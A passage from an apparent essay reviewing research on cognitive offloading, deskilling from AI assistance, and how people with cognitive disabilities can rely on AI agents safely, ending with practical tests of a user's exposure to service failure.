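Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a list or an alarm, to reduce mental work. Psychologists have studied it mostly in healthy adults doing short tasks on a computer. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews a series of experiments in which people drag numbered circles off the screen in order, but must remember to send a few of them in a different direction. They can rely on memory or set a reminder by moving those few circles towards the correct edge in advance.

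In one version, people earn ten points for each special circle they remember unaided and fewer if they use reminders. Reminders are the better choice when:

**points with reminders × accuracy with reminders > 10 × accuracy from memory**

Someone who remembers 55% unaided and 100% with reminders should therefore choose reminders whenever reminders earn more than 5.5 points. People tend to choose reminders even when they earn less than that, partly because many people underestimate their memory and partly because remembering takes effort. When researchers paid people for good performance, this bias shrank but didn't disappear. People also stick with what they are used to. After researchers made them either use reminders or rely on memory, they tended to continue with the same method when they had a free choice.

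People who use too many reminders in this sense lose points. In everyday life, the extra reminders usually take a few seconds, which seems worth it for the benefit. In one of the experiments, people forgot about 45% of the special circles unaided and about 5% with reminders. A 2025 brain-imaging study, *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle*, found a similar gap, with accuracy of about 60% from memory and 96% with reminders.

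Setting too few reminders may be the bigger risk for people whose memory is failing. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues describe, older adults overestimated their memory and did worse than younger adults even when both groups could set reminders. An older person who refuses reminders to keep their brain fit gives up a large, immediate benefit for an uncertain one.

Gilbert and colleagues consider fears of long-term harm overstated because those fears rest on short-term evidence. One experiment found that using reminders had no effect on people's unaided memory shortly afterwards. This result is also short-term, so it can't rule out harm after ten years of use.

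### When the reminder fails to appear

People remember less of what they offload. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 people copy patterns and made offloading harder for some of them. Those people did worse at the copying but remembered the patterns better in a surprise test. People who let an agent keep their appointments will probably remember fewer of them, but not having to remember them is largely why they delegate the task.

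In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) tested what happens when a trusted reminder does not appear. They asked 320 students to learn pairs of words, then press a key and type the second word of a pair whenever the first appeared during another task. Some students first had a session in which promised reminders always appeared. In the next session, the researchers told students either that reminders were certain to appear or that they had a 50% chance of appearing, then withheld the reminders from about half of each group.

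Students who were certain of getting reminders spent less time thinking about the words while they waited. They responded correctly to 76% of the words when the reminders appeared. When the reminders didn't appear, they responded correctly to 15%, compared with 21% among students given a 50% chance of reminders and 29% among students who weren't promised any. Dupre and Ball call the evidence for the drop from 29% to 15% equivocal. The experiment also used only students and short delays.

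Even if the drop is real, it doesn't mean that the students had lost the ability to remember. They had probably put less effort into remembering these particular words, and could make the effort next time if they knew they needed to. They were exposed if the service failed, but that is easier to put right than a lost skill.

The figures also give a rough idea of how unreliable an aid has to be before trusting it is a mistake. If *f* is the share of occasions on which the reminder fails, a trusting user does worse than someone with no reminders only when:

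**76 × (1 − f) + 15 × f < 29**

The reminder would have to fail about 77% of the time. But that calculation treats every lapse as equally serious, and missing one dose of insulin can matter more than remembering 50 birthdays. People who rely on an agent for anything dangerous to miss need a second reminder that doesn't come from the agent.

### Skills people stop practising

Reminders leave most of a task to the person, whereas AI can now do the task itself. A few recent studies, mostly of professionals and students, have looked at how this affects their skills.

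*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The fall is worrying, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of it.

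In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The quiz followed a single short task, so it measured how much people learned at first, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

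The kind of help an AI gives may matter as much as whether people use one. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that nobody could use AI for. They could ask the chatbot for the answers, so they may have practised very little mathematics. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the harm.

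These studies make it plausible that a person who stops filling in forms will get worse at it. None of them followed people with cognitive disabilities or lasted for years, so they can't show how quickly this would happen to the man, or whether his other abilities would decline too. How much the loss matters also depends on what the skill is for. Doctors and programmers need to understand work that AI may get wrong, and pupils are at school to learn. The man may not want to be good at benefit forms, but he still needs to know enough about his own claim to spot a false answer.

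### Losing the wish to decide

There seems to be even less evidence on whether people who use agents for months lose the confidence or the wish to make their own choices. One reason for concern is that people in the offloading experiments tended to stick with whatever they had done first. If an agent answers every invitation from the day the man sets it up, he may never decide which ones he would rather answer himself. The same tendency could work in his favour if he starts by making those choices himself and delegates only the typing.

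Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should not try to increase users' engagement or reliance for its own sake, but that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve should get help with that. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, the model can provide it while helping them find other support in their life. A section on real-world ties, added to OpenAI's Model Spec in October 2025, says the company's models should support users' connections with other people and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

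Asking what a person would endorse on reflection suits everyday delegation well, because it lets the man hand over forms for good while he learns to write his own emails. But the agent has to find out what he wants, and his continued use of it is poor evidence because it may just be habit. The agent could ask him every few months which tasks he would like back. The rules also describe only how the companies want their models to behave, so they aren't evidence of how the models affect people who use them every day.

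### An aid for life

Disability scholars object to treating the need for help as a problem in itself. They argue that everyone depends on other people and on machines, but that others notice it mainly when the person is disabled. People rarely tell a manager with a secretary to practise booking trains in case the secretary leaves. Bennett, Brady and Branham (2018), in *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design*, argue that designers should pay attention to how people create access together, including the work that disabled people contribute. A disabled man who needs his sister's help with forms may also be the person she relies on to listen when her marriage is ending.

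On this view, an aid that someone needs for life is no more a failure than a wheelchair is. R.P.'s case supports this, because she did worse when she tried to manage without her aid. As the independent living movement argued, what matters is whether the person directs the help.

Everyone depends on others, but losing that help harms some people more than others. A manager whose secretary is ill for a week is inconvenienced, while R.P.'s morning routine broke down within days of her losing the pager. If people need an aid permanently, its providers should have to keep it working, affordable and replaceable. Teaching the user to need it less may be neither possible nor fair.

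### Fading help where someone wants to relearn

Some people do want a skill back. A woman in the first year after a head injury may hope to return to an office job, and someone with ADHD may be tired of needing help to answer friends. For them, an agent could reduce its help in steps as they manage more themselves.

Suppose the woman wants to write her own emails again. At first the agent drafts a reply and she edits it. Then it lists the points she needs to answer and she writes the sentences. Later it only asks what she wants to say, and in the end it only reminds her that a message is waiting. She moves to the next step once she is happy with, say, eight replies out of ten, and moves back if she has a bad week. No trial has tested this sequence, but it resembles the hints that helped the Turkish pupils, because she still does the part she wants to learn.

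Human support can be reduced while people keep using the technology. *Feasibility of an Intervention for Patients with Cognitive Impairment* (Andreassen, Hemmingsson and colleagues, 2020) describes eight Swedish patients who used RemindMe, a calendar that sent text messages and asked for a reply. For two months, they also had a weekly 15-minute conversation about how it was going. Some had scheduled too many reminders at first and needed help reducing them. After two months, the conversations stopped and the patients decided whether to keep the calendar. Some said their spouses no longer had to remind them of things. The study was too small to show whether the conversations caused this, but such support takes little time to provide.

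A prompt can help even a person with dementia resume part of a task that someone else has taken over. In the study by Cannings and colleagues, one carer watched her husband make a sandwich with a tablet's help, and planned to let him make his own lunch that way instead of making it for him. An agent that ordered his lunch every day would have fed him just as well, but he would have had no part in making it.

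The person should choose whether the agent gradually reduces its help, and should know when it is doing so. An agent that did less without saying so would look broken to someone who relied on it. The pager results also suggest caution for people with poor executive function, who were less likely to keep their gains. Nobody should switch off reminders for essential medication to test whether someone still needs them. Someone whose dementia is progressing will usually need more help over time.

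### When the service stops

The NeuroPage service ran from the Oliver Zangwill Centre, a rehabilitation clinic in Cambridgeshire, and at one time charged about £60 a month for a pager. NR Times' *Oliver Zangwill Centre to close* (May 2022) reported that the centre was to shut, with a recommended date of 30 June. The article doesn't mention the pagers or what happened to the people who used them. The planned closure shows how little notice people may get when they rely on a specialist service. AI companies can also raise prices, withdraw products or change a model suddenly, as happened with Weinberg's synthetic voice.

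The man could use four practical tests to check how exposed he is. Nobody has validated them, and a poor result is a reason to fix the arrangement before considering removing the agent.

Someone who hands tasks to an agent can start by trying to explain what it has done. If a friend asks on Friday evening what happened to a benefit form, the user may check the agent's summary or the office's receipt before answering, because this isn't a test of memory. A user who can still only say "it's sorted" needs a clearer summary or needs to take part earlier.

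Next, he changes a rule by telling the agent to stop answering his sister's messages. She sends one the following day. If it gets an automatic reply, either he couldn't find the right setting or the agent didn't follow it. He should also be able to change the rule back without help, or know who to ask.

To test how he would manage in an outage, he and his friend pick a quiet day and switch the agent off. Medication reminders still come from a separate alarm, and the bank still pays the rent by standing order. He has a sheet of paper with the week's deadlines and three phone numbers, and ringing his sister for help counts as managing. He will probably do better in the test than in a real outage, since people who know they will get no reminders make more effort to remember. A real outage would come without warning, so the sheet should always be up to date and on the fridge.

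Finally, he tests whether he could switch to another helper. He asks the agent to put his contacts, deadlines and rules in a file he can read. His friend uses the file to set up a different agent, or gives it to a human assistant, and the new helper drafts replies to three old invitations. It might accept dinner in a packed restaurant because only the old agent's memory included the fact that crowded rooms exhaust him. He can then add this to the file before he needs to switch.
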